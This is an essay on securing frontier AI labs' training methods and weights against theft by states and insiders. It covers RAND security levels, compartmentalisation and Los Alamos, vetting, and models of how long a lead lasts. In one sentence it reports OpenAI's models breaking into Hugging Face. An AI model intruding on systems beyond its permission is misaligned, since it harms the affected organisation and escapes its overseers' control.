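AI 2027 is a detailed scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over most AI research within a few years. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Its assumptions about theft are set out in *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), one of the few attempts to quantify the problem.

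Dean rates the security of weights and of secrets separately. He considers a company's secrets secure against a class of attacker if the company can almost always stop that attacker from getting more than one of the ten most important kilobytes of secrets from the past month. One kilobyte is about half a page of text. Stealing the weights in time would require moving about two terabytes a month. Dean says stealing the secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth, but by his figures the ratio is two billion.

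He expected OpenBrain's protection of secrets to stay at about level 2 until the end of 2026, enough to stop a lone professional hacker but not a criminal syndicate. By then, he expected about 2,000 employees to have broad access to the latest methods and 20 of them, or 1 per cent, to be leaking to China as spies or under coercion. He estimated the share at 0.5 per cent in 2024, which he considered roughly consistent with the rate among the top thousand people in the Manhattan Project.

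Even with these leaks, DeepCent stays about six months behind until early 2027. It then steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2, and significantly narrows the gap. In this scenario, stolen weights have a more dramatic effect than stolen methods. But Dean doesn't say how far behind DeepCent would have been without the leaks, so readers can't tell how much he thinks the leaks helped.

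Some of his figures draw on small polls of people at AI security workshops. Of 27 respondents, 21 agreed that a state would probably steal a leading American company's weights before 2030. Ten people at another session gave an average chance of 51 per cent that a group of 200 top researchers in an American government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if the government had tried to screen such people out. If the risks are independent, that implies a rate of about 0.4 per cent per person. This is well below Dean's peak of 1 per cent, though these 200 would have gone through stricter screening.

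The forecast of weak security has held up fairly well. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AI Cyber Global Risk* (2026) reports that workshop participants were concerned that many AI laboratories still had security closer to that of a start-up or university. In July, Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's shared code repository with the time and money available to a single professional hacker. If the repository held some of the company's most important recent methods, its protection was then below even Dean's level 2.

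Dean's six-month gap is also close to the published estimates of four to seven months, although those compare released models and he meant the best models inside each company. Public cases are too few to check his figure for compromised employees. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, of economic espionage to benefit China and theft of trade secrets. The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August, but the theft convictions stand.

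The forecast looks less accurate on Chinese companies. Dean expected them to keep few secrets until 2027, but reports appeared in early 2025 that DeepSeek's engineers had to hand in their passports. He also expected China to start merging its companies into one national project around the middle of 2026, but in September American agencies were still accusing six separate developers of distillation. His two scales don't cover distillation, though it became the most visible way of extracting abilities from American models. The later part of the scenario depends on the theft of Agent-2's weights, which is not predicted until early 2027.

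## What strong protection would demand

A company can guard its training methods against most criminals with measures that banks and defence contractors already use. Keeping those methods from a determined state would require changing where its researchers work, whom they talk to and how they travel. RAND's five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, cover this range. Each level should withstand the attacker class with the same number, and each includes the measures of the levels below it.

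### The five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a benchmark for each level, consisting of the measures experts would expect to find at a company with that degree of protection. A company may get the same result by other means, so it need not adopt every measure.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Change for a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateur | Intrusion detection; test models kept off the public internet | Almost none |
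| ISL2 | Lone professional hacker | Encrypted disks, managed phones, exit procedures for leavers | Sends no secrets by text or personal email; sees only the sensitive research her team needs |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Codenamed compartments, background checks, software that looks for unusual behaviour | No personal laptop or USB stick; limits on screenshots; spot checks |
| ISL4 | Most state operations | Offline production networks, shielded rooms, separate encryption keys for each compartment | No phone in secure areas; searches on leaving; remote work only from approved sites |
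| ISL5 | Most top-priority state operations | Isolated buildings, government-style clearances, separate suppliers | All work on site; one compartment per person; perhaps a home there too |

The first two levels are cheap, and RAND thinks many developers may already meet them. One ISL2 rule, which applies only to AI companies, is that they shouldn't train public models on secret documents without a review, because customers might get the models to repeat the contents. Under ISL2, managers should also share sensitive research only with those who need it. Outside researchers reached OpenAI's shared code repository in July 2026, which suggests that even a leading developer may not fully meet this standard.

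At ISL3, a company treats its own staff as a possible source of theft. Software learns how each employee usually works and raises an alert if someone who normally opens ten documents a day opens 300. Tags on restricted files stop people from saving them to a personal cloud account. Limits on copying text would have hindered Linwei Ding, who pasted Google's files into a notes app before he uploaded them. These rules are inconvenient, but security-conscious defence contractors already follow similar ones.

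### From a strict company to a guarded site

ISL4 is a much bigger step because a company can no longer rely on ordinary software and hardware at the most important points. A leading intelligence service may know of flaws in both that the makers haven't found. The company therefore has to add physical barriers. It disconnects the most sensitive systems from the internet, bans Wi-Fi where people work on secret methods, and replaces hardware on a short schedule. It also shields rooms so that a nearby receiver can't pick up the faint radio signals computers give off, and masks the sound that reaches the windows.

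Staff would notice the rules about their own lives even more. The company would review their publications, give them guidance on social media, and compare building-entry logs with travel and messages to look for signs of disloyalty. People in powerful technical roles would have to take holidays, so that a colleague covering for them might notice anything they had hidden. The company would also ban outside AI coding assistants, though it could run its own model inside the secure network.

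ISL5 removes most of the remaining flexibility. Nobody works on protected methods from home, and staff may not discuss them outside approved rooms, even with each other. The rules allow no exceptions in an emergency, so an engineer couldn't log in from home to fix a failing training run. Buildings must meet the standard that American intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive material, and construction and approval can take years.

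Even this wouldn't guarantee secrecy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say ISL4 can "likely" stop most standard state operations, but they say only that one could plausibly claim ISL5 would stop most top-priority operations.

The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that the strictest measures were very disruptive and that stopping a state required them. They disagreed about whether a particular company's methods were worth that disruption. RAND leaves that judgement to the companies and doesn't estimate how much the measures would slow research, which a company would need to know before deciding.

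### Dividing the recipe

Compartmentalisation means dividing secrets so that each person and system can reach only the parts they need. A company first decides how to divide them, and might separate model design from the preparation of training data, or current methods from plans for future ones. It then lists who may access each compartment, enforces the list through its login systems, and sets a procedure for passing information between compartments.

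Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow one request through all five levels. It comes from Dr Chen, a researcher who works on training data and wants to know how a training recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data. At an imaginary company with no compartments, her colleague pasted the whole recipe into Slack.

At ISL1, any employee can log in to another team's repository and read everything in it. At ISL2, she has no access, so she asks her manager, and the other team's leader sends a summary that answers her question without giving the recipe.

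ISL3 makes this arrangement formal. The two teams have codenames, ALPINE and SUMMIT, and an ALPINE researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings. The company's systems log the transfer and raise an alert because ALPINE has never sent SUMMIT anything before. An insider who tried to collect secrets from many teams would trigger many such alerts.

At ISL4, two ALPINE staff have to approve the request. The summary carries a hidden marker unique to Dr Chen, so a leaked copy would point to her. The operating system also tags any document she makes from it. ALPINE's files have their own encryption keys, so even an attacker who controlled every SUMMIT server couldn't read the files.

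At ISL5, she doesn't know who works in ALPINE. She sends her question through an administrator who isn't allowed to see technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the answer, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it to her building on a storage device under a two-person rule.

An attacker who takes over Dr Chen's account can get the whole recipe at ISL1 but only a summary from ISL2 onwards. Much of the benefit against this attack comes from the move to ISL2, which is the cheapest step. The later steps protect against a careless manager, an intruder who controls whole systems, or an employee who works for a foreign service.

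Any summary can also leave out something important. The ALPINE researchers have to guess what Dr Chen needs, and she can't ask about a problem she doesn't know exists. If the recipe fails with a kind of data that only her team is considering, both teams may miss the problem until the training run.

Compartments hinder research more when progress comes from combining ideas. Ten findings can form 45 pairs. If a company puts five findings in each of two compartments, 25 of those pairs are split between compartments. With five compartments of two findings each, 40 are. Most pairs are useless, but someone usually has to know both findings to spot a useful one. A few senior researchers could see everything and look for combinations, but they would then be the best people for a spy to recruit. An AI agent that could search every compartment would create the same weakness.

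### How much smaller groups help

If each person with full access to a method has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year among *n* people is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is 63 per cent for 1,000 people and 5 per cent for 50.

Dividing the same 1,000 people into 20 compartments of 50 limits each leak to a twentieth of the methods. The chance that at least one compartment leaks in a year is still 63 per cent, but the company loses on average 5 per cent of its methods rather than 63 per cent. This helps less if a single compartment holds the method that rivals most want.

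The formula works best for accidents, such as a careless remark at a conference. A state chooses whom to approach, so people's chances of leaking are neither independent nor fixed. A standard state operation has a budget of $10 million, enough to spend $10,000 on each of 1,000 people or $200,000 on each of 50. If the extra attention raised each person's chance of leaking to 1 per cent, the risk of a leak from the group of 50 would be about 40 per cent. At 2 per cent each, it would be about 64 per cent, and the smaller group would be no safer than the larger one.

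An average can also hide one very vulnerable person. Suppose 49 of the 50 would never leak, and one, who has large gambling debts, has a 5 per cent chance of leaking. The average is still 0.1 per cent. A state that finds the gambler can ignore everyone else. If it offers to pay his debts, his chance of leaking, and therefore the chance of a leak from the whole group, might rise to 50 per cent.

Restricting the know-how to a small group helps most if the company uses the group's small size to look after its members properly. A security team can know 50 people, but not 1,000, well enough to notice when one is in trouble and help before a foreign intelligence service exploits the problem.

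### Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project tried both strict compartments and free discussion. General Leslie Groves, who ran it for the US Army, wanted each person to know only what their job required. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, tens of thousands of people operated uranium plants without knowing what the uranium was for. Compartments suited a factory, where most workers followed set procedures.

Compartmentalization was much less suited to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, its director, argued that scientists had to discuss the whole problem to solve it. Groves disliked the idea but largely gave way. In return, the laboratory accepted isolation. The army fenced the site, censored letters and restricted travel, and scientists lived there with their families. Inside the fence, staff with a white badge could attend a regular colloquium on the laboratory's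 progress and problems. Edward Condon, the associate director, resigned after about six weeks, partly over the security rules.

Free discussion helped in ways nobody could have planned. The mathematician John von Neumann visited in autumn 1943 with knowledge of explosives from other war work. He suggested a faster way to drive a plutonium core inwards, and he and the physicist Edward Teller saw that this could also compress the metal, so a bomb would need less plutonium. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group discovered that the simpler gun design wouldn't work with plutonium from reactors, and Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion within weeks. If only a small, closed group had known about implosion, the change would probably have taken longer.

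Richard Feynman described how secrecy slowed a group of young soldiers who ran calculations on punched-card machines. At first nobody told them what the numbers were for, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to explain the purpose, they finished nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the soldiers also found ways to run several problems at once, though Feynman thought they did so because they finally understood the work.

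Strictly compartmentalizing information could also be dangerous. Segrè visited Oak Ridge and found staff storing uranium in ways that might start a chain reaction, because nobody had told them of the danger. Feynman then went there to explain the risk.

The openness at Los Alamos exposed secrets to several Soviet spies who worked there. Stricter compartmentalization might have limited what some of them learned, but it wouldn't have kept implosion from Klaus Fuchs, who needed to know about it for his calculations.

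The example of Los Alamos supports putting a strong barrier around a fairly open group. This resembles ISL5's guarded site, but ISL5 would be stricter because of its rule of one compartment per person. An AI company would find the outer barrier harder to build than Los Alamos did. Scientists there accepted censored letters because their country was at war, and no rival laboratory nearby was offering them more money and an ordinary life.

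### Preparing for level 5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has drafted the most detailed plan for protection against top-priority state operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) starts from level 5 of RAND's scheme for securing model weights. It also covers AI research and software that would help an adversary build comparable models, so it applies to know-how.

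The group wants companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore focuses on work that takes years. Chip designers, for example, must include security features before they finalise a design, because customers can't add them to a finished chip. Constructing secure buildings and vetting staff also take a long time. Six months is still long compared with the lead a company may be protecting, which recent estimates put at four to seven months. A company that waited for proof of theft might lose its lead before the protection was ready.

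In the draft's design, a company develops and trains its models on a network with no outside connection. Separate enclaves within that network hold the weights, and a physical limit on outgoing data makes copying them impractical. Researchers and AI systems can experiment more freely on the rest of the network, so even under this design know-how would have weaker technical protection than weights and would depend more on the outer barrier and the people inside.

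Everything connected to the network has to be in a "Red Zone", a sealed area with interlocking doors, no wireless devices and normally no windows. Computers that handle the weights go in metal enclosures that cut radio signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their power. An office in San Francisco can be a Red Zone, so researchers wouldn't all have to move to a remote site.

The staffing rules may be harder to meet than the building rules. Thiergart and colleagues divide jobs into five levels of sensitivity, with the highest meant for the custodians of model weights. Only people cleared to that level can enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Taken literally, these rules would require a company to clear nearly every researcher to the highest level or have custodians escort the others all day. A later version of the rules could solve this by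 adding a separate category for researchers who never touch the weights.

The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet people well enough, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the strongest states. If the links can't be secured, staff would have to carry large transfers between sites on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model in several places. How much of the building standard a company needs depends on whether it is worried about theft of its methods or only of its weights. The contributors include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy chief of Anthropic, but being listed doesn't imply that they endorse the draft.

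### What the companies have promised

Public commitments fall well short of these plans, and they say far more about weights than about know-how.

In May 2025 Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 security standard, meant to protect model weights from criminals and most other attackers without state backing. The standard didn't cover sophisticated insiders or state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic. The company's policy at the time also required it to pause development if it couldn't reach the necessary level of security soon enough.

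That changed in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic now thinks some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Otherwise Anthropic might fall behind, which it believes would be bad for safety. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, separates recommendations for the whole industry from a roadmap for the company. A company can revise a roadmap more easily than a promise to stop. In April, for instance, Anthropic reported that it had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects, and replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

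OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires models with "High" capabilities to have adequate safeguards before release, and those with "Critical" capabilities to have them during development as well. Sella Nevo, who worked on both RAND studies and favours much stronger protection, objects in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that this commits OpenAI to no concrete security measures, even for models that make terrorism more likely.

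After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite that framework (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). It had also tightened security around a new model, Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, restricted network access, more monitoring and stronger encryption of the weights. Some of these measures would also make training methods harder to steal, although OpenAI introduced them because of what Astra could do.

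Google DeepMind tied its February 2025 framework to RAND's security levels for protecting model weights. It recommended level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research, but only level 2 for one that could substantially help someone cause mass deaths. Nevo objects that level 2 wouldn't stop a criminal syndicate or an insider.

None of these three standards from 2025 committed the companies to keeping training methods secret from a state. The companies may protect their methods better than they promised, since they have a commercial reason to, but outsiders can't hold them to more than they promised.

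### What governments require and offer

The main laws on frontier AI also focus on models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights, but the act doesn't set a security level or require developers to describe how they secure training methods.

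Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act's explanatory section mentions algorithms, along with weights, servers and datasets, as things a developer could secure. That passage helps courts interpret the duty but doesn't create a separate one.

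American export rules could in principle cover know-how. Sharing a controlled technology with a foreign employee in California legally counts as an export to the employee's country. But general methods of training AI models have mostly stayed off the control lists. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 to control exports of the most advanced model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule.

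Existing government help consists mostly of advice. The National Security Agency has had a centre for AI security since 2023, and in May 2025 it joined American and foreign agencies in publishing guidance on protecting AI data. The FBI warns companies about espionage and investigates suspected theft. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told agencies to work with developers against hackers and insider threats, but the plan doesn't provide companies with shielded buildings or security-cleared staff.

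Companies can't buy government clearances for their staff. A firm normally needs a sponsor and a contract that involves classified information, and the clearance covers access to the government's secrets rather than the firm's. AI companies with defence contracts can have some cleared employees, but they can't use the clearance system to screen everyone who works on a training recipe.

Nevo proposes a much larger role for the state. The government would first build small secure data centres for running finished models, then full-scale ones costing tens of billions of dollars. It would own the centres and run them with private partners, as it does with some national laboratories. Intelligence agencies would attack companies' defences every quarter, using methods that commercial testers can't. They would also share warnings, and employees would have a clear procedure for reporting threats.

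Nevo doesn't expect competing companies to pay for strong protection themselves. A shared government facility would spare them much of the cost, but it would also give the government more control over them and easier access to their secrets.

### Vetting and nationality

The security case for vetting is that someone with large debts, a hidden loyalty or relatives under a hostile government may be easier to recruit or threaten, and a company that knows this can limit the person's access or offer help. The case for vetting some foreign nationals more closely is that their governments may have power over their families, and American investigators often can't check records in their home countries.

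Private companies can do only part of the vetting. Thiergart and colleagues propose a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long questionnaire for government security clearances, with interviews for the most sensitive jobs and a new check every 13 to 18 months. But a company can't search intelligence files, and federal law bars most private employers from requiring lie-detector tests. Government vetting can also fail. Aldrich Ames passed two CIA lie-detector tests while spying for the Soviet Union.

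Even good vetting mostly flags innocent people. Suppose 3 of 2,000 employees from one country are spies, and a check catches 90 per cent of spies but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 100 innocent people and probably all three spies, so fewer than 3 per cent of those flagged would be spies. Being flagged could justify a closer look at an employee, but not dismissal.

At ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit access to people cleared by a single country, for example to cleared Americans. A company that adopted this rule on its own could break the law, because American employers generally may not reject people for their national origin. They also may not reject refugees and many permanent residents for lacking citizenship, unless another law or a government contract requires citizenship. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle claims that it had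 used export rules to justify demanding unnecessary documents from non-citizens. Nevo suggests that Congress could create exceptions for sensitive AI jobs, and cites the screening rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.

A rule requiring American birth would have kept Fuchs out of Los Alamos, but not Theodore Hall or David Greenglass, two spies who were born in New York. It would also have excluded Segrè, whose group found the flaw in the plutonium gun and who was still an Italian citizen when he joined. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen too in December 1942, when his team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor for the Manhattan Project. AI companies would lose even more, because slightly more of the top AI specialists working in the United States come from China than from America.

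The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, shows how a campaign against espionage can go wrong. Its successes included the conviction of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aircraft-engine technology and was sentenced to 20 years in prison. But many other cases accused academics of failing to disclose Chinese funding or posts, without alleging that they had stolen secrets. Prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an academic at the University of Tennessee.

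MIT Technology Review examined 77 of the initiative's cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter had been convicted by then. That figure understates the strength of the cases, because some were still pending and some defendants were in China, where American courts could not reach them. When the department ended the initiative, it said it had found no evidence of bias in its decisions to prosecute. But it accepted that the name and the grouping of cases had created a harmful impression that the department applied a different standard to people with ties to China.

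The campaign also frightened people nobody had accused. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities and reported in 2023 that 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, and not everyone who thinks about leaving goes. But researchers who do leave take their know-how with them, possibly to the country the policy was meant to keep it from.

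Security measures can drive experts to a rival, as happened with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 American officials accused him of communist sympathies and revoked his clearance. They restricted his movements for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the development of its ballistic missiles.

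## What a lasting lead would require

Whether strict security is worthwhile depends on how much longer it would make a lead last and what the leader would do with the extra time. A lead is lasting if it holds long enough for a stated purpose. A company that only wants to sell a new model before a competitor offers an equal one may need three or four months. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on the race to build very powerful AI, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States needs a lead of one to two years so that it could, for example, take an extra six months at the most dangerous stage to make the systems safe.

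### A model of the lead

Suppose the rival is always using the methods the leader had *T* months ago. The lead in methods is then *T*, and it depends on whether a leak (including theft), inference from the leader's products or the rival's own research comes first:

*T* = min(time to leak, time to infer, time to rediscover)

If methods leak after 3 months, and the rival would otherwise need 12 months to rediscover them and longer to infer them, the lead is 3 months. Perfect security would extend the lead to only 12 months. Imperfect security could provide most of this benefit, because delaying leaks to 10 months would give a 10-month lead.

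If a company's methods would leak after 18 months but a rival would rediscover them after 6, the lead is 6 months and even perfect security would not extend it. The company would do better to spend the money on research.

Real delays vary from one method to the next. If leaks and rediscoveries each have a constant chance of happening every month, with the same averages as before, the average lead is 1/(1/3 + 1/12) = 2.4 months in the first example and 1/(1/18 + 1/6) = 4.5 months in the second. Perfect security would add nearly ten months in the first example. It would add one and a half in the second, because some methods leak before rivals rediscover them, even though most don't.

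A company could estimate how long rivals take to rediscover its methods by recording when it found each one and when someone else first published it. These estimates would tend to be too long, because rivals may use a method for months before publishing it. They would also omit methods that nobody else has published.

Differences in computing power add to the lead. Assume, as in the historical estimates, that the leader's methods improve threefold a year and its computing power grows fivefold. If the leader has *R* times the rival's computing power, its overall lead in months is

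(*T* ln 3 + 12 ln *R*) / ln 15

| Lead in methods | Rival has equal computing power | Rival has a fifth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 8 months |
| 12 months | 5 months | 12 months |

In the first example, perfect security therefore adds nearly four months to the overall lead over either rival, while a fivefold advantage in computing power adds about seven months.

Stealing a developer's weights can erase much of its lead at once, but the effect depends on which model is stolen. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that a follower must steal models the developer is still using only internally to reach the leading edge. If a company keeps its best model in-house for six months, a thief who waits for the public version gets one that is already six months old.

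Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether to merge Western AI developers, accounts for the risk of theft by reducing the expected length of the lead. If there is a 50% chance that theft will cut a 12-month lead to 2 months, the expected lead is 7 months. Lowering that chance to 20% raises the expected lead to 10 months. A government that plans a 6-month pause can't rely on the average, though, because a theft would leave it with only 2 months.

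### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner published his essays in June 2024, soon after OpenAI dismissed him. He uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do the work of human experts, and "superintelligence" to mean AI much more capable than people. His case for secrecy has five main premises.

| Premise | His grounds in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI could arrive by 2027 and soon lead to superintelligence, which would decide military competition | Past growth in computing power and improvement in methods | Unresolved |
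| Companies are already developing the methods AGI needs | They were running short of text and had turned to reinforcement learning and synthetic data | Reinforcement learning produced the reasoning models |
| These methods will put American companies years ahead if they stay secret | Leading companies had stopped publishing | The best open models are months behind |
| China can easily steal the methods | Thousands of staff had access, with few controls | Security was weak, but no such theft is public |
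| Safe development needs a lead of a year or two | A lead of a month or two would force both sides to race | Untested |

He concluded that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and that the damage would be irreversible. He also thought methods needed protection from states years before weights did, because the methods companies were discovering in 2024 would go into every later model.

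His evidence on security was largely hearsay. He described researchers talking at parties and screens visible through office windows, and he quoted the investor Marc Andreessen's assumption that China was downloading American companies' research every night. OpenAI disputed his description and said it had dealt with the 2023 breach before he joined, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The break-ins of 2026 support his description better than the evidence he had at the time.

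The claim that secret methods would put American companies years ahead is more doubtful. Aschenbrenner expected these methods to be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power. He complained that the United States was imposing large costs on its own investors to make computing perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese developers, while American companies leaked methods worth just as much. At the historical rate, a year of progress in methods would offset a threefold disadvantage in computing power. But if only 30 per cent of that progress is secret, as Mertens and colleagues' figures suggest for frontier models, a year of secret methods would offset only about a 1.4-fold disadvantage.

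Aschenbrenner believes companies can keep such secrets. He estimates that only dozens of people at a company need to know how to implement a given breakthrough, even if many more know the basic idea. His example is quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street, which stay ahead even though an employee could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation. The example is imperfect. In April 2024 Jane Street sued two former traders and their new employer, claiming they had taken a highly profitable strategy. Trading firms also often use non-compete clauses, which California doesn't enforce.

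He also cites a wartime secret. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons and found it suitable for a nuclear reactor. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe got the same measurement wrong, and the German project chose scarce heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner thinks publishing Fermi's result would have exposed the mistake. Later historical work makes the case less clear, because German officials also learned that purer graphite might work and judged it too expensive. The example still fits the model, because keeping the result secret was valuable when an error in the rival's own research had slowed rediscovery.

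### What happened to the forecast

The forecast period ended in June 2026, and outsiders still can't tell whether the forecast came true. Nobody has publicly shown that China stole a key training method in those two years, but a successful theft might stay hidden for much longer.

Aschenbrenner had named reinforcement learning as a likely source of the next breakthrough, and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon used it to match OpenAI's o1 on a mathematics test.

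OpenAI had taken unusual care to keep the method behind o1 secret. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a 2025 Financial Times report, describes a policy called "information tenting", which greatly reduced the number of people who could see new algorithms. Staff who worked on o1, codenamed Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in shared offices. Someone may have leaked the method, but DeepSeek more probably found it independently. If so, OpenAI lost its lead even though the method never leaked.

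Two later reviews tried to grade the essays, and Anthropic's Claude models did much of the work for both. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, reports Claude's judgement that security was still about as inadequate as Aschenbrenner had described. The review also found that he had not foreseen that China would innovate independently or that open models would stay near the frontier. Edison (2026), in *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard with the same title as the essays, calls Aschenbrenner's prediction of a durable American advantage the one clear error. A commenter objected that open models were still far behind and that investors evidently believed in the advantage. Edison replied that heavy investment may show that companies expect to be first, but it doesn't show that rivals can't follow a few months later.

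This grade may be too harsh, because Aschenbrenner expected a lead of years only if companies kept their methods secret, and he didn't think they would. A gap of a few months is as consistent with the leaks he forecast as with rivals quickly rediscovering the methods themselves.

The two years provide clearer evidence against his view that Chinese developers would be stuck without American breakthroughs. DeepSeek's published research shows that they could make important advances themselves. He may still be right to warn about espionage, but stopping it would add less to the lead than he thought.

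### When AI does the research

The value of a lead depends on how much the leader can discover in that time, which could be far more if AI systems did most of the research. At the historical rate of improvement, threefold a year, a six-month lead makes the leader's methods about 1.7 times as efficient as the rival's. If AI systems made methods improve ten times as fast, the same lead would equal five years of progress at the historical rate, and the leader's methods would be 243 times as efficient as the rival's. A shortage of chips for experiments might keep the acceleration well below tenfold.

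Occasional thefts would be less useful in such a world. A method that a spy had copied three months earlier would be as outdated as one from two and a half years ago is today, so the spy would need continuous access. A rival with only human researchers might still need 12 months to rediscover a method, but one with equally fast AI might need little more than a month.

A rival could steal such AI. The weights of an automated researcher would give the thief much of the skill that documents leave out, and Aschenbrenner says this kind of theft is perhaps what worries him most. According to Antena 3, Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, has warned that both companies are moving quickly towards AI that can improve itself.

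Aschenbrenner writes that any American lead "would vanish" after such a theft. It would at first, but the leader could regain it if the thief had too few chips to run copies of the AI researcher and test their ideas as quickly. If the thief's research went half as fast as the leader's, it would be three months behind after six months. By then, the leader might have skipped safety work for fear of losing the race.

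Automated research might make some secrets easier to keep. If AI agents found and applied new methods with little human help, few employees would need to know the details, and spies would learn less from coaxing or coercing them. But the agents would record their findings in files, and an intruder who controlled an agent could ask it for a summary. Aschenbrenner expects companies to run automated researchers on the large computer clusters that normally serve customers. Those clusters would then need as much protection as training clusters.

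### Chips, a state project or an agreement

Besides better security, an advantage in chips can help a lead last. In the model, it helps even if every method leaks. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that chip controls and heavy investment could let the United States keep or widen its lead, provided it can protect its breakthroughs from theft and sabotage. Large stocks of chips, unlike know-how, can't be passed on in a conversation. But Chinese companies can buy smuggled chips or rent computing power abroad, and a shortage gives them a reason to develop more efficient methods and support domestic chipmakers.

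The United States has also loosened its policy on chip exports. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. A commenter on Harris's review wrote in April 2026 that the Chinese government was discouraging these imports to help Huawei, a domestic chipmaker. Aschenbrenner doubts that an American advantage in computing power will last, because he thinks China could build the largest data centres more easily than the United States.

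Aschenbrenner therefore puts more faith in the state. In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. It might be a joint venture between the government, cloud companies and AI developers, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site. The government could vet staff more thoroughly than a company can, imprison people who leak, and have its intelligence agencies test the defences.

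Forethought is much less sure that a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to protect and more money to do so, but China would try harder to break in and might attack before the defences were ready. A very large project could also employ more people than several companies do now, which would give spies more targets. Instead of merging the companies, the government could provide them with strong security or require it of them. China might respond to an American merger by merging its own developers, which could cancel any gain in speed.

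The project would also have to attract researchers. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would sooner join a start-up than move to rural North Dakota. Sella Nevo replied that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups who work directly with the weights of frontier models. This is less reassuring for know-how, because far more researchers need access to a method than to the weights.

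An agreement between rivals could reduce the lead each needs. If the United States and China both stopped at a certain level of capability for six months, neither would need to be six months ahead to do safety work. Each would have to verify that the other had stopped, and inspectors could count chips in large data centres far more easily than they could detect a better training method. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a limit on computing power would have to fall by two-thirds a year to hold capabilities steady.

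Coxon expects Chinese companies to try to catch up if American ones stop, but he also thinks racing ahead gains the Americans little, because China could steal their progress at any time. If he is right about theft, a lead is a poor substitute for an agreement with China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for discussing incidents, but neither measure, as reported, limits what companies may build. The Trump administration has rejected calls to slow down, citing competition with China.

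### The case against secrecy

Secrecy slows research. RAND researchers who studied government security rules in seven American compliance systems, in industries such as nuclear power and health care, warn that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, shut out small firms and harm American competitiveness. Aschenbrenner accepts that strong measures might slow a company by perhaps 10 per cent, which gives each company a reason not to go first. He argues that the country would still gain if every company adopted them, because a national advantage from research at 90 per cent of the current pace is better than no advantage. He also thinks companies will eventually have to accept strict rules, and that phasing them in would be less disruptive than imposing them suddenly.

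His comparison assumes that everything leaks without security, nothing leaks with it, and the rival can't find the methods by itself. In the model, the benefit of security depends on how quickly the methods leak and how quickly the rival rediscovers them. If security lengthens a lead from 3 months to 12 but slows the company to nine-tenths of its full speed, the lead is still worth 10.8 months of progress at full speed. If rediscovery takes only 6 months and leaks take 18, security slows the company without lengthening its lead.

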